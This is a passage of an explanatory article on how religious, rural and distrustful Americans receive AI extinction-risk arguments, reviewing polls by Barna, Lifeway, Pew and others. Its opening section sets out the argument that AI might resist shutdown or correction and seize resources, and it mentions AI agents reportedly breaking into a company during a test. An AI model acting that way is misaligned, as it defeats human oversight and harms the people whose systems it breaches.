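# How AI risk arguments are received in religious, rural and high-distrust communities

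## The AI risk argument and the publics who hear it

The AI risk argument is the claim that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction, chiefly because people lose control of it. For decades it circulated mainly among computer scientists, philosophers and a few wealthy donors. It now also reaches churchgoers, residents of farming counties, and people who have little trust in governments, companies, scientists or the press. Much of the research on these audiences is American.

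Campaigners who want limits on AI would like the support of religious, rural and high-distrust communities, but nobody yet knows what form that support would take. Outreach might build a lasting coalition, or it might polarise the issue along party lines, as happened with climate change in the United States. The warnings could also become tied to conspiracy theories.

### From capable machines to catastrophe

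Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out the argument in six premises while working for the funder Open Philanthropy. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* is a plainer version from a charity that gives career advice. Boiled down, the steps are these:

1. Companies are trying to build AI systems that make and carry out long plans and that outperform the best humans at work that brings power, such as science, business strategy and persuasion. The rewards for success are enormous.
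2. Developers train these systems on data instead of writing their behaviour line by line, and so cannot reliably fix which goals a system ends up pursuing.
3. A system with almost any long-term goal will get further if it keeps running, keeps that goal, and gains money, computers and influence. Resisting shutdown or correction therefore serves the goal.
4. Competition pushes companies and governments to deploy some of these systems anyway, with enough access to the world that people cannot get control back.
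5. Humanity permanently loses power over its own future, and perhaps everyone dies.

Small cases of misplaced goals already exist. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. This mistake is harmless in a video game, but the worry is that a system able to plan around the people trying to fix it could make the same one. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where contamination spreads but is not trying to spread and is not smarter than the clean-up crew.

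Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, systems must be able to undermine control, be inclined to do so, and be used in a setting that gives them the opportunity. In February 2026 they judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of this kind. They made that judgement before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.

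Experts disagree about nearly every step of the argument. Carlsmith gave each premise a rough probability, assuming the earlier ones held, and estimated about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. A year later he had raised his estimate to more than 10%. Others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. As *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs his case, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen dismisses the argument as unfalsifiable religious speculation, and finds a contradiction in a machine able to destroy the world yet so limited that a bug could derail it. The first objection is awkward to raise with a congregation because it uses "religious" as an insult.

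Most public worry about AI concerns how people use it. An employer replaces staff, a company sells a chatbot that a lonely child cannot stop using, a police force scans faces in a crowd, or a propagandist floods a website with false stories. The AI risk argument concerns AI that nobody controls. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat jobs, manipulation and crime separately from loss of control, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) also treats misuse by bad actors separately.

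The boundary is not strict, though. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases where humans deliberately release a highly autonomous system in its category of loss of control. Bengio and colleagues also mention a "passive" form, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that their own control weakens. People can easily fear this passive form without ever having heard of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all mental tasks.

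### Who made the argument, and why listeners care

In 1863, the novelist Samuel Butler imagined machines ruling the world. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, wrote in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control, and the mathematicians I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised similar concerns. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published the best-known book making the argument. Since then, much of the money and staff behind it has come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to find how to do the most good. About 80% of respondents to the movement's own 2022 survey were atheist, agnostic or non-religious, and about 3% leaned right.

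The heads of AI companies now make the argument too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes several of them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". A listener who distrusts technology companies can take these statements as an admission that their products are dangerous. The same listener can also ask why people who believe this keep building AI, and decide that the talk of extinction is advertising or an attempt to get rules that would shut out smaller rivals. Critics in the press raised that suspicion in 2023, after Altman, Amodei and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and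 nuclear war.

Some people also have reservations about scientists. Barnes, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Are scientists biased against Christians?*, found that American science students perceived a bias against Christians in science, and that evangelical students (Protestants who stress conversion, the authority of the Bible and spreading the faith) perceived more of it than Catholic or non-Christian students. More generally, the ten studies in *The Immoral Landscape?* suggest that people largely trust and like scientists, but think them obsessed enough with knowledge to be capable of immoral conduct. These perceptions presumably make it easier to believe that a laboratory would build something monstrous, but harder to take a scientist's advice on what to do next.

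Sometimes a single signatory can lead people to distrust a warning. According to *Talking with Each Other about Science*, a review of a book by the geneticist Francis Collins, white evangelicals were the American group most likely to refuse the Covid vaccine, some of them because they feared that Bill Gates was putting tracking chips in it. Gates also signed the 2023 statement on AI risk, which gives anyone who believes the chip story a reason to doubt its warning.

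### Three overlapping publics

The religious public takes guidance from a faith and its leaders. The rural public lives outside cities and their suburbs. The high-distrust public has low confidence in government, companies, science or the press, whatever its party or faith. A person can belong to more than one of these groups, and a Pentecostal rancher who distrusts the press belongs to all three.

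Religious, rural and high-distrust communities differ too much to be treated as a single "conservative America". Black Protestants vote mostly Democratic and white evangelicals mostly Republican, though their religious beliefs are often similar. Black Protestants also have their own reasons to doubt official assurances, given the history of segregation and medical abuse. Catholics are split between the parties and recognise the authority of the Pope, which neither group of Protestants accepts. A rural non-believer may vote as his evangelical neighbours do but would not take a pastor's word as they might.

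Being religious and being right-wing can be linked to opposite views on regulating AI. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a survey about AI that might have experiences of its own. Among the public, more religious respondents were more supportive of regulating or banning such systems, while more right-wing respondents were less supportive of regulation.

The best figures on trust by denomination come from England, where religion and party are less closely aligned than in America. *Trust in scientists and doctors* (Pickering, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 11,173 people on a seven-point scale. Compared with non-religious people, Pentecostals trusted scientists about half a point less but trusted doctors about as much. Evangelicals did not clearly trust either profession less, while Muslims had lower trust in both. The largest gap was among people who preferred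 not to state their religion, who trusted scientists 0.6 points less. Politics mattered more than religion. Trust in scientists fell by 0.17 points for each step to the right on a scale from 0 to 11, so the difference between the two ends is larger than the gap between any two denominations.

The same variety can exist within a single faith. In *Faith, Science, and Choice*, researchers asked university students of one religious background to sort statements about vaccines by how much they agreed, and found three outlooks. Some students combined their faith with trust in medical institutions, some distrusted those institutions and wanted to decide for themselves, and some trusted the science but still insisted on personal choice. Students in all three groups saw their position as compatible with their religion.

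### Four questions for every case

Given this variety, a finding that some community "fears AI" says very little. Four questions make it more useful:

1. Do people think AI is dangerous?
2. What do they think the danger is?
3. Whom do they believe about it?
4. What do they want done?

Two hypothetical listeners both tell a pollster that AI is "a threat". Loretta is a retired nurse and a leading member of her Black Baptist church in Georgia. Wade raises cattle in Nebraska and has not been to church since his wedding.

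Loretta worries that her grandchildren let a chatbot do their thinking, and that a thief could copy her voice and rob her sister. She trusts her pastor and her old colleagues from the hospital, and she wants Congress to regulate the companies. Wade worries that the government and big companies will use AI to watch him and tell him what he may do on his own land. He trusts two neighbours and a man on the radio. He strongly opposes a new federal agency and would like AI kept out of his county.

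Neither of them is thinking of an AI that escapes its makers' control. A campaigner for a treaty on superintelligence could count on the woman's support at most, and any support she gave would be for other reasons.

Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025 for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*. In the survey, 57% rated the risks of AI to society as high and were asked to explain why in their own words. Only 17% of that group, or roughly one adult in ten overall, gave the difficulty of controlling AI as their main reason. More of them named the erosion of human abilities and connections (27%) or damage to accurate information (18%), and 11% named crime and other malicious uses. Even the 17% probably overstates how many had the AI risk argument in mind, since the man Pew quotes to illustrate that answer complains that society will be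 too slow to regulate AI, which is as much a worry about legislators as about the technology.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A survey can establish how common an answer is if the sample resembles the population and the question has one meaning, but neither can be assumed here. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country study of attitudes to military AI, uses a single "AI risks" score that combines agreement that AI will destroy jobs, help parties manipulate voters, take control over our lives and threaten humanity's existence. Loretta and Wade could get the same score. Fewer people agree when a question asks only about the worst case. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier polling, reports that 12% of Americans feared catastrophic outcomes from high-level AI.

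Unrepresentative samples can also mislead. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers 89 people who attended a talk at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would end in extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among newcomers to the topic, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. This is decent evidence that an evening's discussion can change the views of interested newcomers at a university. But the audience had chosen to come, and 93% of them already thought the risk should be a global priority, so a church audience in Alabama might respond quite differently.

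Survey experiments are better at isolating causes because researchers randomly assign people to see slightly different versions of a message, so a difference in their answers must come from the change. Chu, Pink and Willer (2021), in *Religious identity cues increase vaccination intentions and trust in medical experts*, showed 1,765 unvaccinated American Christians an endorsement of the Covid vaccines by Francis Collins, who then led the National Institutes of Health. Some participants saw a version that also presented Collins as a Christian and mentioned the faith of many other medical experts. This version raised trust in Collins by 8.4 points out of 100, and by more among the most religious, but it raised willingness to get vaccinated by only 1.5 points.

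That is a clear messenger effect, a change in how people receive a message that is due to who delivers it. The result also suggests that a Christian spokesman may not be enough to persuade people, since they can warm to the speaker and barely change their views on the substance. How far this applies to AI is unknown, because vaccine campaigners ask people to make one decision in the near future, while people who argue that AI is a risk ask them to support policies that may never come to a vote.

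Ethnography, the long observation of a community from inside, suits the questions about meaning and trust. An observer who spends a year with a congregation can learn whether members repeat a sermon about AI at home or quickly forget it, and whether those who expect the world to end soon take warnings about AI as a call to act or as a sign to wait for. But studying one congregation doesn't show how many others are like it.

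Press reports are the first sources to appear, and they are nearly the only ones for events as recent as the AI researchers' warnings of September 2026. They can establish that a bishop gave a speech or that a county board voted, but they are a poor guide to opinion because reporters seek out the angriest person at a meeting and seldom talk to people who stayed home. In high-distrust communities, some of those people would not have talked to a reporter anyway.

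Comparisons between groups are also hard to interpret because faith is correlated with age, party, education and region. Catholic News Agency reports that 46% of Americans in Generation Z (born 1997 to 2012) had no religion in 2024, compared with 19% of the Silent Generation (born 1928 to 1945). If older people were warier of AI for reasons unrelated to religion, believers would look warier than non-believers even if faith had no effect. Region could distort comparisons in the same way, since white evangelicals are most numerous in the South. So could education, since a university degree was associated with a third of a point more trust in scientists in the English data.

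Statisticians respond by comparing people who are alike in age, schooling and politics. This helps, but if a church shapes how its members vote, holding party constant hides part of the church's influence. Each added trait also makes the groups much smaller. Pickering and colleagues had 97 evangelicals among their 11,173 respondents, too few to find out whether those on the left and those on the right trusted different people.

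## What surveys find among American Christians

American pollsters can reach far more evangelicals than the 97 in the English data, and several have now asked Christians about AI, with results that seem to conflict. Committed Christians were more sceptical of AI than the public in a survey from early 2024, but more hopeful than the public in one from late 2025. Many of them would trust AI to help them grow spiritually but also fear that it will misread the Bible. Most of these results are less puzzling in light of the questions the pollsters asked, which were seldom about catastrophe.

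### More hopeful than other Americans, and just as worried

Barna Group, a for-profit firm that studies American religion, questioned 1,514 adults online in November 2025 and 442 Protestant pastors that December. It reports separately on practising Christians, meaning self-described Christians who meet set tests of churchgoing and of the importance of faith. Barna's *Christians View AI as a Gift—and a Threat* gives the share of each group that agreed with three statements about AI:

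| Statement | Practising Christians | All adults | Pastors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is making the world a better place | 62% | 53% | 55% |
| AI is improving my life | 66% | 53% | 59% |
| AI is a threat | 57% | 57% | 72% |

"All adults" includes practising Christians, so the gap in optimism between them and everyone else is a little wider than these figures show. The two groups do not differ in their views of the threat.

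Barna also combined the answers into an opportunity score and a risk score, and counted the people who scored high on both. They made up 19% of practising Christians, 10% of non-practising Christians and 7% of people with no faith. Daniel Copeland, Barna's vice president of research, takes this to mean that practising Christians see the tension in AI and are "leaning into it". That may be right, but some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them, and a group with more of these people would also have more who score high on both.

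Much of the worry appears mild on Barna's risk score. Barna classed 38% of Generation Z, 34% of Millennials, 17% of Generation X and 6% of Baby Boomers as seeing high risk. All of these shares are well below the 57% of adults who call AI a threat. So most people who call AI a threat either agreed only weakly that it is one or did not also think it creates more problems than it solves.

In Barna's data, Boomers are the calmest generation about AI, and 73% of them scored low on both risk and opportunity. Believers' older age is therefore unlikely to explain any greater wariness of AI among them, and it may even hide some of their worry. It also cannot explain why practising Christians are more hopeful than average.

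Familiarity is a more likely explanation. Christianity Daily's *44% of Practicing Christians Use AI, but Only 12% of Pastors Feel* reports, from later Barna research, that practising Christians use AI more often than most Americans, at home and at work, and more often than their pastors do. People who use a tool every day usually see some good in it, but people who already like a technology are also more likely to start using it.

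The gap between pastors and practising Christians is harder to interpret than Barna's summary implies. Barna describes practising Christians as the people these pastors lead, but it surveyed only Protestant pastors, while its practising Christians can include Catholics. It also did not match pastors with their own congregations.

Barna produces this research in partnership with Gloo, a company that sells technology to churches. Barna published the pastors' alarm as prominently as their members' enthusiasm. If the partnership has an effect, it more likely influences which questions Barna asks than the results it reports. A seller of church software wants to know whether Christians will use AI for Bible study but has little reason to pay for a question about extinction.

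### Worry about the faith

"Threat" could mean anything in Barna's question. Other items are more specific, and most of them concern the church.

Lifeway Research, which belongs to a Southern Baptist publisher, surveyed 1,200 Protestants who attended services at least once a month. It ran the survey online from 2 to 7 September 2025 and published the results in April 2026. *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* reports that 61% of respondents agreed with the statement "I am concerned about AI's influence on Christianity", including the 30% of respondents who agreed strongly. Another 28% disagreed and 11% were not sure.

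Agreement was higher among people with evangelical beliefs (67%) than among the rest (55%). Lifeway counts people as having evangelical beliefs if they strongly agree with four statements, regardless of whether they call themselves evangelical: that the Bible is the highest authority for what they believe, that it is very important for them personally to encourage non-Christians to trust in Jesus, that his death is the only sacrifice that could remove the penalty of their sin, and that only those who trust in him alone receive eternal salvation. Loretta, the Black Baptist from Georgia, might count under this definition even if she never calls herself evangelical, while a man who uses the word mainly to describe his politics might not.

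Lifeway's other two questions were about sermons, and churchgoers split almost evenly on both. Forty-four percent saw nothing wrong with a pastor using AI to help prepare a sermon, while 43% disagreed. Asked whether they would value a sermon that applied biblical principles to AI, 42% said they would and 43% said they would not.

The churchgoers most interested in hearing a sermon about AI are not the ones most worried about it. Among those who had attended college but had no degree, 67% were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, but only 38% would value a sermon on the subject. Among those with a graduate degree, 58% were concerned and 52% would value a sermon. Interest was also higher among African Americans (51%) than among whites (39%), and among people under 50 than among those over 65. People with evangelical beliefs were more concerned than others but not significantly more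 interested in a sermon.

Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* reports that 83% of practising Christians and 94% of pastors are concerned about AI misinterpreting scripture. Among practising Christians, 65% worry that AI will begin to act as a replacement for God, and 73% worry that people will lose their faith because of it. More practising Christians (72%) than pastors (63%) are concerned about AI replacing spiritual leaders.

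Some experimental evidence supports the fear that AI weakens faith. In the last study of *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, researchers randomly assigned 1,400 people to read about three advances either in AI or in other sciences, matched by field. Reading about AI lowered religious conviction, at least for the moment. The researchers suspected this was because people see AI, like God, as working outside the laws of nature. An effect from a few minutes of reading doesn't show that people would leave a church, but it is awkward for campaigners, since a talk about superintelligence in a church hall also describes a machine with godlike powers.

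None of these worries requires the AI risk argument, since a churchgoer could hold them all strongly while expecting AI's makers to always control it. Some may object to that control itself, because it would let a few companies decide how a chatbot explains the Gospels.

### Did opinion change, or did the questions?

The American Bible Society, a charity that distributes Bibles, surveyed 2,506 adults in January 2024. *Practicing Christians, Scripture engaged more skeptical of AI than general public* (The Christian Post, 2024) reported that practising Christians were more sceptical of AI than the public, as were the "Scripture-engaged", the society's term for people who use the Bible often and let it shape their choices. The Scripture-engaged were less optimistic about AI's future benefits and less likely to think it helps with moral reasoning. John Plake, who edits the society's reports,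 told Faithwire (2024) he thought these people were alert to the moral hazards of letting machines think for us.

Two years later the result seemed to have flipped. In the society's January 2026 survey of 2,649 adults, Scripture-engaged people were more optimistic about the benefits of using AI than people who were not. The society's release, which the Christian radio network K-LOVE carried in *New Data* (2026), describes an upward shift in attitudes.

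The reversal is weaker evidence of a change in attitudes than it appears. A question about AI's future benefits invites a judgement on how the technology will affect society, while one about the benefits of using AI is closer to asking whether it is useful. The release also lists the new comparison under a finding about people who use AI. If the society left out non-users, it excluded believers who avoid AI on principle, who would have been the most sceptical.

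One item allows a direct comparison, though only for the public as a whole. Opposition to pastors or priests using AI to help develop sermons fell from 37% to 32%, slightly more than sampling error would explain. Most of the people who stopped objecting became neutral or unsure rather than approving. In 2026, only 14% of Americans agreed that AI can help them understand the Bible, while 48% disagreed.

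Americans in general did not warm to AI over the same period. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* reports that the share of adults who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, then barely changed, at 51% in 2024 and 52% in June 2026. Any softening the Bible Society found therefore probably concerns particular uses that people have got used to.

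The society's 2024 survey and Barna's 2025 survey can't show a trend because they asked different questions. The society asked about morality, sermons and biblical teaching, while Barna asked whether AI makes life better. A deacon who plans his week with a chatbot but would be appalled to hear it preach could answer the first survey sceptically and the second hopefully without changing his mind.

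### Very few questions about catastrophe

The clearest poll question on whether AI endangers humanity, among those with results broken down by faith, is already old. Reuters and Ipsos asked it in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT came out. According to Daily Maverick (2023), 61% of Americans agreed that AI poses risks to humanity and 22% disagreed. Among evangelicals, 32% strongly agreed, compared with 24% of other Christians.

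The eight-point difference might not come from religion. Gizmodo's *70% of Trump Voters Think AI Threatens Humanity, Poll Finds* reports that in a sample of 4,415 adults, 70% of people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2020 saw AI as a threat, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's voters. White evangelicals voted heavily for Trump, so party alone could explain much of the gap. The phrase "risks to humanity" is also loose enough to cover mass unemployment as well as extinction.

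Set side by side, the surveys that report on Christians show where pollsters' interests lie:

| Survey | Fieldwork | Respondents | Main subjects of the AI questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | May 2023 | 4,415 adults | Risk to humanity |
| American Bible Society | January 2024 | 2,506 adults | Moral reasoning, sermons, biblical teaching, future benefits |
| Lifeway Research | September 2025 | 1,200 Protestant churchgoers | Sermons, influence on Christianity |
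| Barna | November and December 2025 | 1,514 adults and 442 pastors | Benefits, threat, bias, scripture, spiritual advice, loss of faith |
| American Bible Society | January 2026 | 2,649 adults | Use of AI, Bible study, sermons |

General pollsters ask about AI's effects on society but rarely publish the answers by religion. Gallup found Americans split in 2025 over whether AI "threatens to harm humans and society". Pew's June 2025 survey included a question on religion, but it was about the use of AI. The Anglican newspaper Church Times reported in *Most Americans in survey reject AI in matters of heart and soul* (2025) that 73% of all adults in the survey, including atheists, wanted AI kept out of religious advice altogether.

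Pollsters rarely publish answers by religion to questions on extinction, superintelligence or regulation. One possible source is Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence*, which groups 1,067 likely voters into evangelicals, other Protestants, Catholics, Jews, Muslims and atheists. Its headline finding, that 72% of voters are concerned, is again about general concern, and a sample of that size would include very few Jews or Muslims. The Institute for Family Studies has also polled on regulation, but its survey covers party more than faith.

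This gap is strange because it would be easy to close. Pew already knows its panelists' religion, so it would only have to add a question about losing control of AI and publish one more table. Until somebody does this, claims such as "evangelicals fear superintelligence" rest on an eight-point difference from 2023 and a lot of guesswork.

### Religiosity and support for a ban

The best evidence on what religious Americans want done about AI comes from *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, the survey mentioned earlier for its opposite findings on faith and politics. It covers an unusual topic, AI that could feel and perceive. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues showed each of 825 American adults a random seven of fourteen statements about such systems. They chose the sample to match the population by sex, age, ethnicity and politics.

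Two-thirds of the public agreed that governments should regulate these systems now. On a ban, 31% agreed and 41% disagreed. Most (59%) thought AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it.

The researchers then estimated how strongly age, gender, religiosity, left-right politics and frequency of generative AI use each predicted the answers, holding the other four constant. This analysis showed the link between religiosity and support for regulation and bans. Among 582 AI researchers, however, the same analysis showed that the more religious were more likely to say that governments should encourage the development of such systems. The link between religiosity and attitudes to AI therefore differs between groups. Believers who build the technology may see it as a use of God-given talents, though the survey did not include a question about this.

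Three things limit what campaigners can conclude from this. First, the researchers were looking for patterns, not testing a prediction, and with so many statements some patterns will appear by chance. Second, their calculations left out trust in institutions and conspiracy mentality, either of which might explain an apparent effect of faith. Third, and most importantly, Dreksler and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the religious respondents' support for restrictions came from concern about harm to humans, concern about harm to the AI systems, or a general moral caution. Someone who thinks that only God should create a being with an inner life would sign a petition against conscious machines, even perfectly obedient ones, but might not object to a superintelligence that felt nothing.

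### Why believers also ask AI for advice

Another line of research seems to point the other way. *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (Karataş and Cutright, 2023) reports eight experiments with 2,462 participants. The researchers prompted some participants to think about God, then offered recommendations from humans or AI on matters such as films, food, investment funds and dental procedures. Those prompted to think about God relied less on the human recommenders and were more willing to consider the AI.

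The finding has not held up well. Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) closely repeated the original team's five online experiments in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?* and found effects statistically indistinguishable from zero. FORRT, which keeps a public atlas of replications, records this one as a failure, with correlations of 0.03 or less. Karataş and Cutright (2024) argued in *Reply to Moore et al* that the effect depends on how well participants follow the prompt and on what they already think of AI. Moore and colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments, so the idea could still be right, but the evidence is too weak to rely on. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), a study of American attitudes to AI, still cites the original result in its discussion of religion.

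People's reports of their own behavior provide better evidence of a link between religion and openness to AI. For *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026) surveyed 348 Americans in March 2025 and another 347 that September, a little under 60% of them Christian. Participants reported how often they prayed, attended services and sought moral advice from an AI chatbot, on scales from 1 (never) to 7 (once a day or more). In both surveys, people who scored one point higher on religious practice scored about 0.3 points higher on seeking advice from AI, after controlling for age, education, income, social status and politics.

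Zheng and colleagues considered several explanations for why religious people more often ask AI for moral advice. Believers might defer more to authority, attribute minds to things that have none, or see moral truth as something objective that a machine could report. These explained little compared with a simpler answer, that religious people seek more moral advice in general. They more often consulted thirteen other sources that were neither religious nor AI, and this habit accounted for most of the link. Seeing chatbots as moral authorities played a smaller part. The link was also stronger among people with good access to other advisers, so having nobody else to ask is probably not the main reason.

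These numbers call for some caution because respondents rated how often they prayed, sought advice from other sources and sought advice from AI on the same seven-point scale, and some people tick high numbers for everything. That would make the link between prayer and seeking advice from AI look stronger than it is. It would also make the explanation that religious people seek advice from everyone look better than it is.

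Barna's respondents show the same openness. According to Christian Daily's *Most pastors, practicing Christians worry about AI replacing God but use it*, 48% of Christians in the survey would trust AI to help them grow spiritually. Christianity Daily reports that 34% of practising Christians agree that AI's spiritual advice is as trustworthy as a pastor's. Copeland calls the combination of trust and fear "genuinely confounding".

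Believers may treat AI as one adviser among many, and pastors seem to want them to. Religion Unplugged's *Most Pastors Wary Of AI To Interpret Scripture, But Still Use Technology* reports that only 5% of pastors reject AI as a tool for interpreting difficult passages, while 60% want it to set out the main interpretations and leave the choice to the reader, and 10% want it to declare which reading is correct. People also tend to think that others are more easily led than they are, so believers can trust themselves with a chatbot and still worry about what it will do to a relative's faith.

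Support for regulation is also consistent with this. Backing a ban is a view about what companies may build, and someone can hold it while asking a chatbot how to patch up a quarrel, just as many people who drive to work every day want lower speed limits.

Religious faith and AI use may have opposite effects on support for limiting AI. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, people who used generative AI more often were more opposed to banning AI with subjective experience and less likely to think it dangerous to humanity, while more religious people were more supportive of a ban. Practising Christians are now both more religious than other Americans and heavier users of AI, and it is not clear which will matter more when they are asked to support a limit on superintelligence.

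## Distrust of institutions, conspiracy belief and fear of AI

Distrust of the people who build and govern AI might partly explain religious Americans' support for restricting it, but Dreksler and colleagues left distrust out of their calculations. Distrust can also lead people to dismiss the danger, depending on whom they distrust. Wade, the Nebraska rancher, may well think that technology companies cut corners and that the government will not stop them, which would give him good reason to expect dangerous AI. He may well also think that scientists exaggerate to win grants, which would give him good reason to ignore a warning about it.

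These two effects need not cancel out, because they affect different beliefs. Wade can work out for himself that a company might spy on him, so his distrust adds to that worry. But he cannot observe a superintelligence, and nearly everything he could learn about one comes from researchers, companies and the press. If this is right, distrust should correlate with dislike of AI in general, but much more weakly, perhaps even negatively, with belief in the AI risk argument. Most researchers have measured only the general dislike.

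### Conspiracy mentality

*Attitudes towards AI* (Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues, 2024) has the clearest figures on conspiracy mentality, a general readiness to explain events by the secret plans of powerful groups. The researchers recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept 298 after removing careless respondents. Participants rated five statements about hidden influence, for example that many important things happen that the public never hears about, and filled in a twelve-item questionnaire that gives a single score for attitude to AI, from aversion to enthusiasm.

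People with a stronger conspiracy mentality liked AI less, with a standardised coefficient of −0.22 after controlling for age, gender and eight other personality traits. Someone one standard deviation higher on conspiracy mentality scored about 0.18 points lower on a five-point attitude scale. Conspiracy mentality explained 4% of the variation in attitudes, and all eleven predictors together explained 14%. The link is therefore small, and many conspiracy-minded people still like AI reasonably well.

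The link also comes from an unusual group. About two-thirds of the participants were men, more than two-thirds had a degree, and all of them earned money online. The average participant was mildly positive about AI. A study of people who avoid the internet because they think somebody is watching might well find a stronger relationship, but they are hard to recruit for an online survey.

A single score cannot separate fear of catastrophe from a dislike of chatbots. The reasoning behind these studies suggests that conspiracy-minded people mostly fear the people who control AI, whereas the AI risk argument is about nobody controlling it. Stein and colleagues mention theories that powerful people want to replace certain individuals with machines, or that vaccines contain chips for surveillance. Babiker, Alshakhsi and colleagues (2025), in *Attitude Towards AI*, similarly suggest that believers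 may expect an evil force to use the technology.

A conspiracy mentality can turn people against AI or against its critics, depending partly on which conspiracy theories are circulating. Some theories cast the critics as the plotters, including the claims that China pays for opposition to data centres and that a coordinated campaign was behind the warnings of September 2026. Stein and colleagues collected their data before either claim existed.

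*Suspicious of AI?* (2025) comes closer to the AI risk argument, and its results are less comfortable for campaigners. It reports four studies with 1,897 participants, including samples from the United States and China. In the experiments, participants believed more strongly in conspiracy theories about AI when they learned that it was more autonomous and that people and AI depended less on each other, mostly because they saw it as a greater threat to society.

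The AI risk argument more or less describes a highly autonomous system that no longer needs people. Explaining the argument accurately might therefore make conspiracy theories about AI more believable, even if the speaker never mentions a plot.

How worrying this is depends on what counts as a conspiracy theory. The researchers had in mind both the belief that authorities will use AI to oppress humanity and the belief that AI itself will do so. The second is close to the AI risk argument's conclusion, and some computer scientists hold a version of it. If participants mainly came to believe the second, they may just have drawn the obvious inference from what they read. If they came to believe that officials were planning to enslave them, the warning did become tied to a conspiracy narrative. The overall result covers both kinds of belief, so it doesn't show which happened.

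### Trust in science, companies and government

Research on trust has a similar measurement problem. In May 2024, Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen surveyed 1,330 American adults for *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, asking how much eight possible outcomes of AI worried them. People with more "trust in science" worried less. Each step up a seven-point trust scale went with 0.17 points less concern, also out of seven, or about one point between the two ends of the scale. Each step up in religiosity went with 0.08 points more concern. Party affiliation made no difference.

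This result does not show whether people who doubt scientists' honesty worry more about AI, because the "trust" question measured optimism about what science does to society. It asked whether science can overcome almost any problem or instead creates new problems in place of old ones. A researcher who spends her career warning about superintelligence would probably choose "creates new problems", and would then appear in the data as someone who distrusts science.

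Losing control of AI is not among the eight outcomes either. They include faked photos and audio clips meant to sway an election, telephone scams, robot carers and kindergarten robots that look like kittens. The closest item is that robots might become conscious, which is not the same as people losing control of them.

Another item comes closer to measuring institutional trust. Respondents who thought Silicon Valley's innovators should have the freedom to innovate were less concerned, again by 0.17 points per step, and much more supportive of further development. The paper also cites earlier work by Yang and colleagues, who asked people directly whether they trusted scientists and technology companies to act responsibly. Those who did were more supportive of developing AI. Both results fit the idea that distrust of AI's makers raises concern, but neither shows how people respond to a warning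 from those makers.

Differences in income or wealth could explain some of these patterns. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, in which wealthier respondents were more optimistic about AI and more trusting of existing institutions. People on low incomes may distrust institutions because they have been treated badly by them, and fear AI because they expect to lose their jobs to it, without either attitude causing the other. Palm and her colleagues controlled for income, however, and found slightly more concern among richer respondents, so the pattern varies with the questions and the sample.

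Distrust also shifts between groups when power changes hands. In the first study of *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Castelo and Ward surveyed 400 Mechanical Turk users and found that conservatives were more averse to AI. Axios Harris polling reported by The Washington Times (2026) shows that Republicans and Democrats viewed AI companies about equally in 2024, but that by May 2026 Republicans had become more favourable and Democrats had almost no favourable views left. According to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), Democrats are now also more likely to doubt that the government can regulate AI effectively.

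Opinion on catastrophic risk may also depend on which party holds the White House. In a 2023 poll, Trump's voters were more likely than Biden's to see AI as a threat to humanity. In a 2025 poll described in Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said that AI will threaten the future of humanity. The two polls used different questions and samples, so the apparent reversal may not be real. But if opinion does change with the party in power, a campaign that recruits people because they distrust the government could lose many of them at the next election.

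### The Heartland poll

Distrust of human officials might even make people want AI to replace them. In December 2025 the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, publicised a survey that seemed to show this. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025) gives the results from 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39, surveyed by telephone and online from 31 October to 2 November. Asked whether they would support taking power from most human lawmakers and giving authority over most public policy to an advanced AI, 41% said they would, 49% opposed it and 10% were not sure. In the same survey, 36% would let AI determine people's rights and 35% would let it control the world's largest militaries.

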